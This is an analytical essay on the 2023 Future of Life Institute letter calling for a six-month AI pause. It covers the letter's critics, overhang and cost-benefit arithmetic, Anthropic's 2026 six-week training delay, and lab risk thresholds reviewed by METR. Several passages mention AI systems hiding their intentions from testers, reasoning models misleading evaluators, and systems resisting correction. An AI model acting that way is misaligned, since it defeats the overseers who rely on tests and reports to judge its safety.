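Many of the people most afraid of AI agreed that the pause was too short. Peggy Noonan wanted it to last years. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and Nate Soares, who worked with him, signed but thought the letter did not go far enough. Mowshowitz put the columnists' objection on his list of bad arguments and replied, "Yes, we know." He was glad of the letter but expected the pause to have "very little impact on the pace of progress".

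So hardly anyone disputed the prediction itself. The letter's supporters thought the six months would be useful for something other than slowing AI down.

### What the six months were for

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute wrote that its "central hope" was that the companies racing to develop AI would stop and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It admitted that the rest of its programme, such as new regulators and an auditing system, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but said the pause would help by channelling political will. It gave the example of the UN agency UNESCO, which had already used the letter to press governments on AI ethics.

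This is candid, but it doesn't explain why training should resume after six months if the governance work takes longer, though the letter did say "at least" six months. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, asked the signatories, "Why six months? Why not six weeks or six years?"

Aaronson was confused about this until a friend in academic AI, a long-standing sceptic of AI doom, explained why he had signed the letter. Researchers had started writing papers about the safety of ChatGPT, but OpenAI made that work obsolete a few months later by releasing GPT-4. They were now writing about GPT-4, and the friend wondered whether they would have to throw that work away too when GPT-5 came out. Aaronson concluded that six months might not be enough to save civilisation but was "just enough"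 to get papers into academic conferences.

OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. If companies replace their models faster than anyone can study them, the public is always using a system whose faults nobody has had time to find. A six-month pause would give researchers that time, even if it did not delay the arrival of dangerous AI at all.

Alexis Hunt, who favoured a pause, made a good practical argument against six months in a comment under Aaronson's post. Hunt would have chosen 18 months, wanting a deadline long enough for a government to write sensible rules but short enough to force it to write them. A government would miss a deadline that was too short and have to extend it, and could then extend it again.

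Mowshowitz gave the most developed defence. He saw the pause as a rehearsal, because laboratories that had stopped together once would more readily trust each other to stop again. He compared it to the tests that ARC, a non-profit safety group, ran on GPT-4 before its release to see whether it might threaten human existence. The tests accomplished little in themselves, partly because the finished GPT-4 was substantially more capable than the version ARC examined, but they helped prepare for better ones.

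The weakness of this defence is that a rehearsal teaches little if the participants give up nothing. Companies that stop for six months when they had no big training run planned have not shown that they would stop if doing so disrupted their plans.

### From March to September 2023

No laboratory announced a pause. Meyer noted on 30 March that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded. Two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". In May he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months.

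If that was true, OpenAI came close to doing what the letter asked without agreeing to it. OpenAI could still have been training a model stronger than GPT-4 without calling it GPT-5, and Altman also said that the company was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had ignored. But GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, so the proposed pause seems to have fallen between OpenAI's largest training runs.

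The models that other companies released in those months, including Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, were not clearly stronger than GPT-4. The only good candidate for a clearly stronger model trained in that period is Google's Gemini Ultra. Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, announced the finished models that December and released Ultra in February 2024. Ultra beat GPT-4 on most of the tests Google published, mostly by small margins. Epoch AI has estimated that training Ultra took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times its estimate for GPT-4.

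The pause would therefore probably have stopped one very large training run for up to six months, though there may have been others that nobody disclosed. On this evidence, Bloomberg's editors were right that a pause would have done little to halt advances, but the harm to innovation would also have been small.

The outcome Aaronson's friend feared did not happen either. No publicly available model clearly beat GPT-4 for almost a year after GPT-4's release, and GPT-5 did not arrive until August 2025. Safety researchers therefore had more than six months with a stable model, even without a pause.

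The companies also did some of the work for which FLI had wanted a pause. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. For models more powerful than those already on sale, they promised outside testing before release and ways to mark AI-generated material. In September Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. None of this came near FLI's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and no outside body could enforce it. Still, it suggests that six months was long enough to accomplish something. The companies did it while continuing development, as the Bloomberg editors had recommended.

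### What followed the letter and what it caused

When the six months were up, Tegmark told The Guardian that he had never expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4, because competition had become too intense. He said many corporate leaders had privately told him that they wanted a pause, but "they were trapped in this race to the bottom", and "no company can pause alone".

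Tegmark's account is hard to check because he did not name the executives, and they risked nothing by telling him they would like a pause. It matches the guess about competitive pressure that FLI published within days of the letter, so he did not invent the explanation afterwards. But he also concedes the columnists' point about the pause itself. If the organiser did not expect a halt, the case for the letter rests on its other effects.

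Tegmark thought those effects large and called the letter a success. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed them:

- The European Union had strengthened its draft AI law.
- Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks.
- The White House had convened emergency meetings.
- Polls showed widespread public concern and an American preference for a slowdown.

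All of these things happened after the letter, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also just appeared and would have brought AI to politicians' attention anyway. Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google in May had its own effect. The useful evidence of the letter's influence is therefore whether the people who acted referred to it, and whether they were already planning similar action.

FLI's best case is Europe. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI law published a letter saying they shared some of FLI's concerns, though not its more alarmist statements, and promising rules for very powerful AI. The text that Parliament adopted in June contained rules for the large models behind products like ChatGPT. However, the law dated from 2021, and its drafters were already arguing over such models before March. FLI's letter probably strengthened their position,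 but it is hard to say by how much.

UNESCO responded to the letter, but only by asking governments to carry out a framework they had adopted in 2021. The hearings and the White House meetings are less clearly connected to the letter. Polls taken after it was published cannot by themselves show that it changed anyone's mind.

Tegmark's broadest claim was that the letter made it "socially acceptable" to voice alarm about AI. In late May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. The letter quite plausibly made the statement easier to sign, although Hinton's resignation and the speed of AI progress must have helped too.

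The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed FLI's letter, was less impressed. In the same press release he complained of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities" and wrote, "No new laws have passed." That was fair for America and Europe, as the European law did not pass until the following year.

Cowen (May 2024) was blunter in *The death of the AI safety movement?*, calling the petition a bad idea that "got nowhere" and guessing that the safety movement had peaked with it in March 2023. He was right that the pause got nowhere, but his guess about the peak now looks badly wrong, given the statement that AI companies' employees signed in 2026.

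### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the key paragraph of his essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy. No incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei would extend the delay if the safety work was not good enough by January, but that he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

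Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group used its model to estimate that the median effect on when dangerous capabilities would arrive was only two to three days, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

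Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A customer choosing a model in the spring will notice if Anthropic's is six weeks late, even if the company's research is hardly behind schedule. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not seem to mind the delay, though the rise may have had other causes.

A 42-day delay can turn into a delay of only two or three days because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. While the run waits, researchers can keep finding better algorithms and preparing better data with the help of their best existing model. The run that starts in January should therefore produce a better model than one started in November would have. Mowshowitz made the same point in 2023, when he suggested that OpenAI could train GPT-5 six months late and get a model with almost six months of extra progress in it.

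AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out the two extreme cases. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a laboratory that pauses catches up with the curve afterwards. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so the laboratory loses the whole length of the pause. If c is the share of the lost progress that the laboratory makes up afterwards, then:

delay = length of pause × (1 − c)

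For Anthropic, taking the middle of Lifland's range:

2.5 = 42 × (1 − c), so c ≈ 0.94

The modelled result is very close to the first extreme. With the same c, a six-month pause would delay dangerous AI by about 11 days. This is not an estimate for 2023, when AI did far less of the research and different companies were involved.

Anthropic may also have given up nothing. Archimedes, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception. A third, Roger Dearnaley, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If so, that could matter more than the delay, because it leaves fewer researchers working on capabilities.

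The AI Futures Project's estimates for other measures support this. Amodei also announced an experiment. Each time a model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research on better ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described this as a small first step towards a speed limit. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

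| Measure | What it restricts | Modelled delay (median or rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay, once | The start of one company's pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Use of the newest model in capabilities research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | The same | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
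| 15% cap on the share of compute used for capabilities | Most capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The last row comes from Dean and Larsen, who argue that a slowdown works only if it cuts an input to AI development or makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. The estimates are for slightly different milestones and are all very uncertain, but their order makes sense. A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies again after every new model, and because AI now does enough of the research that the wait slows the research itself.

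Even the longer waiting periods would delay superintelligence by only months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that the 14-day version would delay it by 37 days. Research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and they concluded that his proposals would not delay superintelligence by that much. Olle Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and had thought that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised that to 85 km/h after seeing the 14-day figure.

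### When every laboratory stops

Anthropic acted alone, whereas the 2023 letter asked every laboratory to stop. A company that waits alone can do so only as long as it is willing to fall behind, because its rivals keep advancing the frontier. A joint pause removes that limit, since no laboratory falls behind the others, and all of them can stay stopped until the safety work is done.

A joint pause would still have left the research running. By the estimates of Ho and colleagues, better algorithms account for about 55% of the frontier's yearly rise, which gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a worldwide pause had frozen the growth in training compute for six months but left the algorithms improving at their usual rate:

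6 months × (1 − 0.55) ≈ 2.7 months

If the companies had kept buying chips during the pause, they could have made up most of the lost time, and the delay would have been close to zero. If the lack of large training runs had slowed research, the delay would have been longer. A delay of a few months at most seems a fair guess.

Larsen and colleagues call this build-up of unused progress an overhang. Someone could leak or steal the new algorithms, and AI could improve very quickly once the limit ended or a company broke it. They do not think this makes such limits a mistake. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier, and regulators could lift the limit gradually. But a pause set to end after six months is about the worst design in this respect, because everyone can prepare for its end.

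A short pause might also help by making a longer one possible. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown lasting many years. This builds on FLI's argument about political will, with a clearer plan for using that will. The plan's success would depend far more on the negotiations than on the length of the pause.

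A six-month pause would have to cover much more than training to delay AI by close to six months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests as a stopgap that Washington forbid any improvement in frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce this would be to make companies use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for research. The signatories of the 2023 letter had ruled out anything so broad. Their pause would have changed little unless it had halted AI research, which Bloomberg's editors mistakenly thought they were asking for.

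## The objection that the letter's safety test could never be met

Bloomberg's editors could tolerate a six-month pause. They objected mainly to the condition that the signatories set for building powerful systems at any time afterwards.

### What the signatories required

In the Future of Life Institute's letter, the signatories wrote that laboratories should develop powerful AI systems only when people are "confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks are manageable. They added that there must be good grounds for this confidence, and that systems with larger potential effects require more of it. They also asked for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

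Bloomberg Opinion's editors called the letter's safety test "a formula for outright stagnation", because nobody can be "fully confident" that a technology will "only have positive effects". The editors added the words "fully" and "only". The signatories asked for confidence rather than certainty, and they presumably meant positive on balance, since requiring that risks be manageable implies that there will be some. The editors also left out the test's second sentence, which makes the test easier for less powerful systems.

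That second sentence is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Suppose a system brings a benefit B if it goes well and a harm H if it goes badly, and p is the chance that it goes well. Building it is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (B + H)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, developers need to be just over 50% confident of the benefit. If the harm would be nine times as large, they need 90% confidence, and if it would be 999 times as large, 99.9%. The required confidence rises as the harm grows relative to the benefit, but it never reaches 100%.

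The editors would have had a better target in "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which they did not quote. Criminal courts use that high standard because they would rather free a guilty person than jail an innocent one. FLI softened it in a footnote, citing a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". Together, the two phrases require near-certainty that a system's risks are not unreasonable. OpenAI could plausibly have met that test for GPT-4, but in 2023 nobody could have met it for a system that might escape human control, or even said what evidence would count.

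The word "developed" causes a further problem. A drug company can develop and test a drug before proving to a regulator that it is safe to sell. The signatories wanted confidence that a system was safe before its development, when there is no finished system to test. Zvi Mowshowitz would have set a different test for each stage. Before building a system, a laboratory would have to be certain only that it could contain the system and that the system did not threaten human existence. The laboratory would then have to publish a thorough risk assessment before deployment.

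Mowshowitz, one of the letter's best defenders, worried most that its burden of proof seemed "not so far from a de facto ban". He compared it to the demands of American drug and nuclear regulators but thought it would be even heavier, and he counted this against the letter. The editors exaggerated the wording of the test but were largely right about its effect, and Mowshowitz agreed with them on that.

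### Whether a pause would ever end

Cowen asked "exactly what kind of proof would be necessary" to let laboratories start again once they had stopped. Aaronson similarly asked the signatories why the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should wait until people know it is safe, would not keep applying forever.

Cowen's fear that politicians would extend the pause indefinitely fits badly with what he had written on his blog, Marginal Revolution, four days earlier. In *Thursday assorted links* (2023), he reported "remarkably little panic about AGI in DC", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks. He also said that America's consumer safety regulator was not going to ban chatbots. If Washington was that relaxed, it is hard to see why it would have kept a pause going for years against the companies' wishes. Congress may be even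 slower to end measures than to start them, but Cowen would have needed to argue that.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who had already criticized the letter, made a fuller argument later in 2023. He divided past moratoriums into those that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA, and those that became lasting bans, such as the one on human cloning. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years.

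His best example is Germany's three-month moratorium on its plan to run nuclear plants for longer, announced after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The government also took the oldest reactors offline, and they never restarted. Parliament voted that summer to give up nuclear power, and the last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, nine days after Bloomberg's editorial.

The German case is an imperfect comparison. Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had relaxed it only months before Fukushima. The moratorium lasted because a large part of the country had wanted the plants closed for decades. AI faced no comparable opposition in 2023, although it might have developed during a pause, as Bloomberg's editors feared.

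Another of Barnett's examples weakens his argument. He listed the 1958 halt to nuclear testing as a moratorium that governments later made permanent through the test ban treaty of 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, less than three years after the halt began, and the United States followed within weeks. The Soviets then exploded the largest bomb in history.

Barnett also argued that an AI moratorium would continue by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Many people worry that a system could hide its intentions from its testers, in which case good test results would prove little. He did not expect anyone to meet a strict standard of proof in six months, and doubted that anyone would in decades. Meanwhile, unused hardware would build up, making the ban look more dangerous to lift each year. He thought that sustaining the ban worldwide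 as computing became cheaper might require a global police state. Barnett was unsure about a brief pause and objected mainly to an indefinite one.

Mowshowitz replied to Cowen that the pause was not a government programme. He said the idea was for the companies that could train something beyond GPT-4 within six months, at most four of them, to agree not to. This only partly answers Cowen, since the signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Mowshowitz was more persuasive in arguing that a two-page letter does not have to settle everything in advance. He compared demanding that it do so to refusing a ceasefire until both sides have agreed on a trade deal.

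The signatories' side offered several conditions for resuming, though none was in the letter:

- Mowshowitz would have resumed after "highly robust checks" that AI was nowhere near threatening human existence.
- Aaronson reported the stricter view of Yudkowsky's camp, that people must understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why they will not do anything bad.
- Alexis Hunt, the commenter who favoured an 18-month pause, wanted rules that covered the dangers people already knew about, and thought it incoherent to wait until they knew all the others.

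Hunt's condition was the most practical, because it is easy to check whether a legislature has passed a law. The mathematical condition is clear, but in 2023 it amounted to an indefinite ban. Future of Life Institute staff gave no condition in their FAQ, though they wrote that stepping back to reassess can "subsequently accelerate progress".

FLI has since moved in the direction the editors predicted, from calling for a six-month pause to calling for a ban with no end date. In September 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which now has more than 134,000 signatures. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. This ban is narrower than the pause because it applies only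 to superintelligence. It also comes closer to answering Cowen, since anyone can survey scientists and voters.

The only direct evidence of how American officials behave after stopping an AI company is from the summer of 2026, and it goes against Cowen. The restrictions that made Anthropic suspend two of its models lasted several weeks. But they applied to finished products that customers were already waiting for, so officials might have found it easier to prolong a halt to training.

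### Existing law and trial and error

Bloomberg's editors thought a new test was unnecessary because AI companies already had to obey liability and consumer-protection law, and had "every incentive" to make safe products. Adam Thierer, writing in 2023 for the free-market blog Technology Liberation Front, added civil rights law and government agencies' power to recall defective products. He wanted new rules to wait for "actual, rather than anticipated, problems". *Stop the AI Pause*, from the Washington think tank R Street, cited the risk framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in January 2023. Bloomberg's editors also praised it, but companies are free to ignore it.

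Existing law suits some harms quite well. If hiring software discriminates against someone, there is a victim who can sue a company that can pay. It suits a catastrophe badly, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If A is what the company is worth and L is the loss from the disaster, then:

share of the loss the company bears = A ÷ L

A company worth $1 trillion that caused a loss of $1,000 trillion would bear only 0.1% of it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives such a company far too little reason to be careful.

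The editors also wrote that the history of innovation is "one of trial and error", and Bailey made the same point the theme of his article. They are right about most technologies, because people usually survive the errors and learn from them, but trial and error does not work when nobody can undo the error. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute complained that even careful companies were experimenting until the results were "manifestly dangerous, and only then considering a pause". It compared this to braking after a car's front wheels have gone over a cliff.

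Small risks add up if developers keep taking them. Suppose each new frontier model has a chance q of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through n models safely is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

The chance of getting through 50 models is about 95% if q is 0.1% and about 61% if q is 1%. In reality, the risk would change from one model to the next because models get stronger and developers learn from earlier ones.

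The record so far supports the editors, since people could recover from every known AI accident since 2023, including OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. Cowen added in his blog post that developers "can't fix for more safety until we see more of the progress". He has a good point, because nobody could study how reasoning models mislead their testers before anyone had built one. But this is a better argument for building a slightly stronger model and then studying it properly than for racing to the next one. And a good record with weaker systems is little evidence of how safe a system that could resist correction would be.

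### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Trial and error appeals most to people who think nobody can foresee what a technology will do, such as Cowen. In "There Is No Turning Back on AI", he wrote that no one had much idea of the changes to come when the printing press was new. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He called existential risk from AI (a risk to humanity's survival) "a distant possibility, just like every other future".

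Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attacked the essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because people have no idea what will happen. Alexander tried several ways to make the argument work, testing each on an imaginary case in which a 100-mile-long alien starship approaches Earth.

One way to estimate the risk from AI is to start from a base rate, how often something similar has happened before, but the rate depends on the comparison. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests that AI probably won't either. Alexander pointed out that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which gives a base rate near 100%. Cowen had given no reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

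Someone might instead argue that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so its chance is 1%. By that reasoning, nobody should worry about the alien starship either, because the aliens might be missionaries, scientists or uranium buyers. Anyone could lower the estimated risk by imagining more possibilities. People also can't assume a danger is zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalled that in early 2020 some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

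Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and complained that Cowen gave no number. But Alexander's rule that people who know nothing about such a statement should give it a 50% chance has a similar flaw to the one he criticised, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If AI could turn out wonderful, disappointing or disastrous, giving each outcome a 50% chance makes a total of 150%.

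Cowen called the attack "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI was "happening anyway", as well as China and Knightian uncertainty, where people cannot put a probability on an outcome. He also wrote that some arguments do not fit LessWrong's categories.

Cowen was right that Alexander had skipped much of the essay. Cowen expected many bad disruptions, though he thought the good would outweigh them, and he never wrote that everything would be fine. His main reason for going ahead was that the old stability was ending anyway. But this does not justify the passage Alexander attacked. If AI is coming whatever anyone does, its danger matters less to the decision, but the danger is no smaller. Knightian uncertainty weakens Cowen's case, because someone who cannot put a probability on an outcome cannot call it "pretty unlikely" either.

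Cowen makes a better argument in his essay, which Alexander did not address. He argues that destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated future in which things still work, so people who talk about AI for long enough will tend to become too pessimistic. That is a good reason to distrust elaborate stories of doom, but it is unclear how much it should lower anyone's estimate, and even a risk well below 33% could be alarming.

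In a Bloomberg column that November, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2023), he came closer to a positive case. He argued that AI was more likely to lower the total risk to humanity than to raise it, because better science would help with dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war. He also thought that financial markets would show it if disaster were likely, because traders could profit beforehand by betting on turmoil. But risk premiums were normal, and almost none of the pessimists he asked had changed their investments.

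The market argument is weak evidence against extinction risk, because a bet that pays out shortly before everyone dies is worth little. It is better evidence that investors did not expect chaos soon. The argument about total risk is more serious, because if it is right, a pause would reduce safety as well as cost money.

### The cost of delay

Bloomberg's editors illustrated the cost with their figure of more than $15 trillion by 2030. They named no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from *Sizing the prize*, a 2017 report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which put AI's contribution at up to $15.7 trillion in 2030. The report came out a year before OpenAI's first GPT model.

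PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) estimated how AI affects companies' productivity and scored how much it could improve different products. It put the results into a model of the world economy and projected that AI could raise output in 2030 by up to 14%, from about $114 trillion without further AI. About $9.1 trillion of the gain would come from people buying better and more personalised products, and $6.6 trillion from productivity.

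The $15.7 trillion is therefore extra output in a single year, at the top of the range. PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* describes it as the potential "size of the economic prize" and warns against treating it as a growth forecast. The paper covers every kind of AI, from digital assistants to machine vision. It does not address how much of the gain would need systems stronger than GPT-4, the only systems a pause would have delayed.

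PwC also modelled a scenario in which AI adoption takes until 2040 to reach the level otherwise expected in 2030. The gain in 2030 is then $11.2 trillion, or $4.5 trillion less. Proportionally, a six-month slowdown would cost about $0.2 trillion of that year's output. The loss would recur in other years, so $1 trillion is a reasonable round figure for the total cost of a six-month pause, though probably an overestimate.

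A pause is worth its cost C if it lowers the probability of disaster by enough. If d is the fall in that probability and L is the loss from the disaster, the pause is worthwhile when:

d × L > C

If C is $1 trillion and L is $1,000 trillion, roughly ten years of world output, then d must be more than 0.1 percentage points. Most people would put the loss from extinction far higher, which would make the required d smaller.

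The variable d is the amount by which the pause lowers the risk from AI, not the risk itself. So although even many sceptics think the risk is above 0.1%, that does not settle the matter in the letter's favour. The table shows what share of the risk a pause would have to remove to be worth $1 trillion. The 5% figure is the low end of the range Alexander gives for the typical AI researcher.

| Risk of disaster without a pause | Share of it a pause must remove |
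|---|---|
| 33% (Alexander) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | All of it |

Two people who put the risk at 5% can still disagree about the pause. If one thinks the pause would remove a tenth of the risk, it is worth $5 trillion to that person. If the other thinks it would remove only a hundredth, it is worth $0.5 trillion, half its cost. Someone who puts the risk at only 1% should still support a pause that would remove a fifth of it.

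Nobody knows what share of the risk a six-month pause would have removed. It would probably have delayed dangerous AI by a few months at most. If a full year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk, a delay of 2.7 months would remove about 2% of it, which is almost exactly the break-even point for a starting risk of 5%. A different guess about the effect of a year's delay would change the answer.

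Cowen's arguments affect both the risk a pause would add and the risk it would remove. If other disasters carry a risk of 0.1% a year, and AI would remove all of it, then getting AI six months later adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. The pause would then have to lower the risk from AI by 0.15 points to be worthwhile. A pause could even raise the risk from AI. Mowshowitz reported the worry of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another writer on AI risk, that calling for a pause too early would make people less likely to believe later warnings.

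His fear of an indefinite extension raises the cost. If there were a 10% chance that a $1 trillion pause would turn into a long one costing $50 trillion, the expected cost would be:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = $5.9 trillion

That makes the bar about six times as high. A long pause would also give safety researchers far more time, so the benefit would rise too if it held.

### Tests written since the letter

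By the end of 2023, *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had at least outlined an answer to Cowen's question about proof. It proposed that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, and resume once they have analysed the capabilities and put adequate precautions in place. This reverses the letter's burden of proof, because developers can carry on until someone finds evidence of danger. The scheme would avoid the stagnation that Bloomberg's editors feared, but FLI's objection to braking at the cliff edge applies to it, and somebody would have to decide which precautions are adequate.

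The laboratories' own safety policies work in a similar way. A company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to automate AI research, and promises stronger safeguards for models that cross it. These are the nearest things to a usable test, but each company writes the test it has to pass. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. The changes may well have been sensible, since nobody could have written good thresholds on the first attempt. But because a company can change its own thresholds, they cannot reassure outsiders in the way a law might.

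On misalignment, Anthropic has no single number to pass. Its report builds a chain of claims instead. One is that severe misalignment running through a whole model without anyone noticing is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it happens anyway. The two chances combine as:

risk = chance of hidden misalignment × chance that the safeguards fail

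Anthropic's words are consistent with very different levels of risk. If "very unlikely" means 2% and the safeguards fail 40% of the time, the risk is at most 0.8%. If it means 0.1% and they fail 20% of the time, the risk is at most 0.02%. The true risk would be lower in both cases, because the model would also have to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. With the $1,000 trillion loss used above, removing a 0.8% risk would justify spending $8 trillion, while removing a 0.02% risk would justify only $0.2 trillion.

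In October 2026 METR published an outside check on this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

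By this account, Anthropic's models would probably pass the test in FLI's footnote, because their risk was not unreasonable, but they would fail the standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The reason they would pass will not hold indefinitely, because every new model is more capable than the last.

Thresholds have proved hard to apply even when a company has written them down. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". This time the reviewers had seen extensive private data. In a companion assessment, METR wrote that much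 of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

The signatories wanted doubt of this kind to stop a company from going further, but companies' own policies do not require them to stop because of it.

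## The objection that the signatories had hidden motives

The columnists argued mainly about the pause and the safety test. On blogs and social media, many critics asked instead what the people behind the letter stood to gain, and they gave three different answers:

- OpenAI's rivals wanted time to catch up.
- Elon Musk resented OpenAI, a company he had helped to found and then left.
- The letter served the longtermist outlook of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), meaning a special concern for humanity's far future.

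Almost none of this appeared on the opinion pages. The Bloomberg Opinion editors called many of the signatories "thoughtful and experienced AI practitioners" and wrote that people should take their concerns seriously. Mark Sullivan came closest to making an accusation when he relayed the suggestion that the rich AI companies might be the real winners. OpenAI was one of those companies, so this suggestion is nearly the opposite of claiming that the letter was a plot against it.

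### Rivals who wanted time

The clearest case that the letter favoured OpenAI's competitors is Spinellis's blog post of 30 March 2023, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. Spinellis pointed out that a limit set exactly at GPT-4 would hold OpenAI back while other companies, some of whose staff had signed, caught up. Spinellis argued that anyone who really wanted to reduce the risk would have set the limit much lower, so that it also covered those companies. The San Francisco news site SFist (2023) made the same accusation more rudely. Parr, in *The Absurdity of the Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, thought most signatories meant well but called Musk's motives "suspect", and noted that researchers at Google and its laboratory DeepMind had signed too.

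These critics were right about the effect. A competitor m months behind GPT-4 could have kept working until it reached the limit, and would then have had to stop as well. If OpenAI made no progress in the meantime, a six-month pause would close the gap by:

ground gained = m or 6 months, whichever is smaller

During a six-month pause, a company three months behind OpenAI would catch up, and one a year behind would halve the gap. Some people who feared AI raised the same problem without accusing anyone. They worried that if OpenAI lost its lead, several companies would end up about equally advanced, and none of them would feel able to slow down later.

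But the limit at GPT-4 is poor evidence of a plot, because an honest drafter might have chosen it too. It would have affected very few companies and stopped only systems that nobody had yet built or tested. The pause might also have hurt Google more than OpenAI. OpenAI seems to have been between large training runs that spring, while Google was training Gemini Ultra, which probably used more compute than GPT-4.

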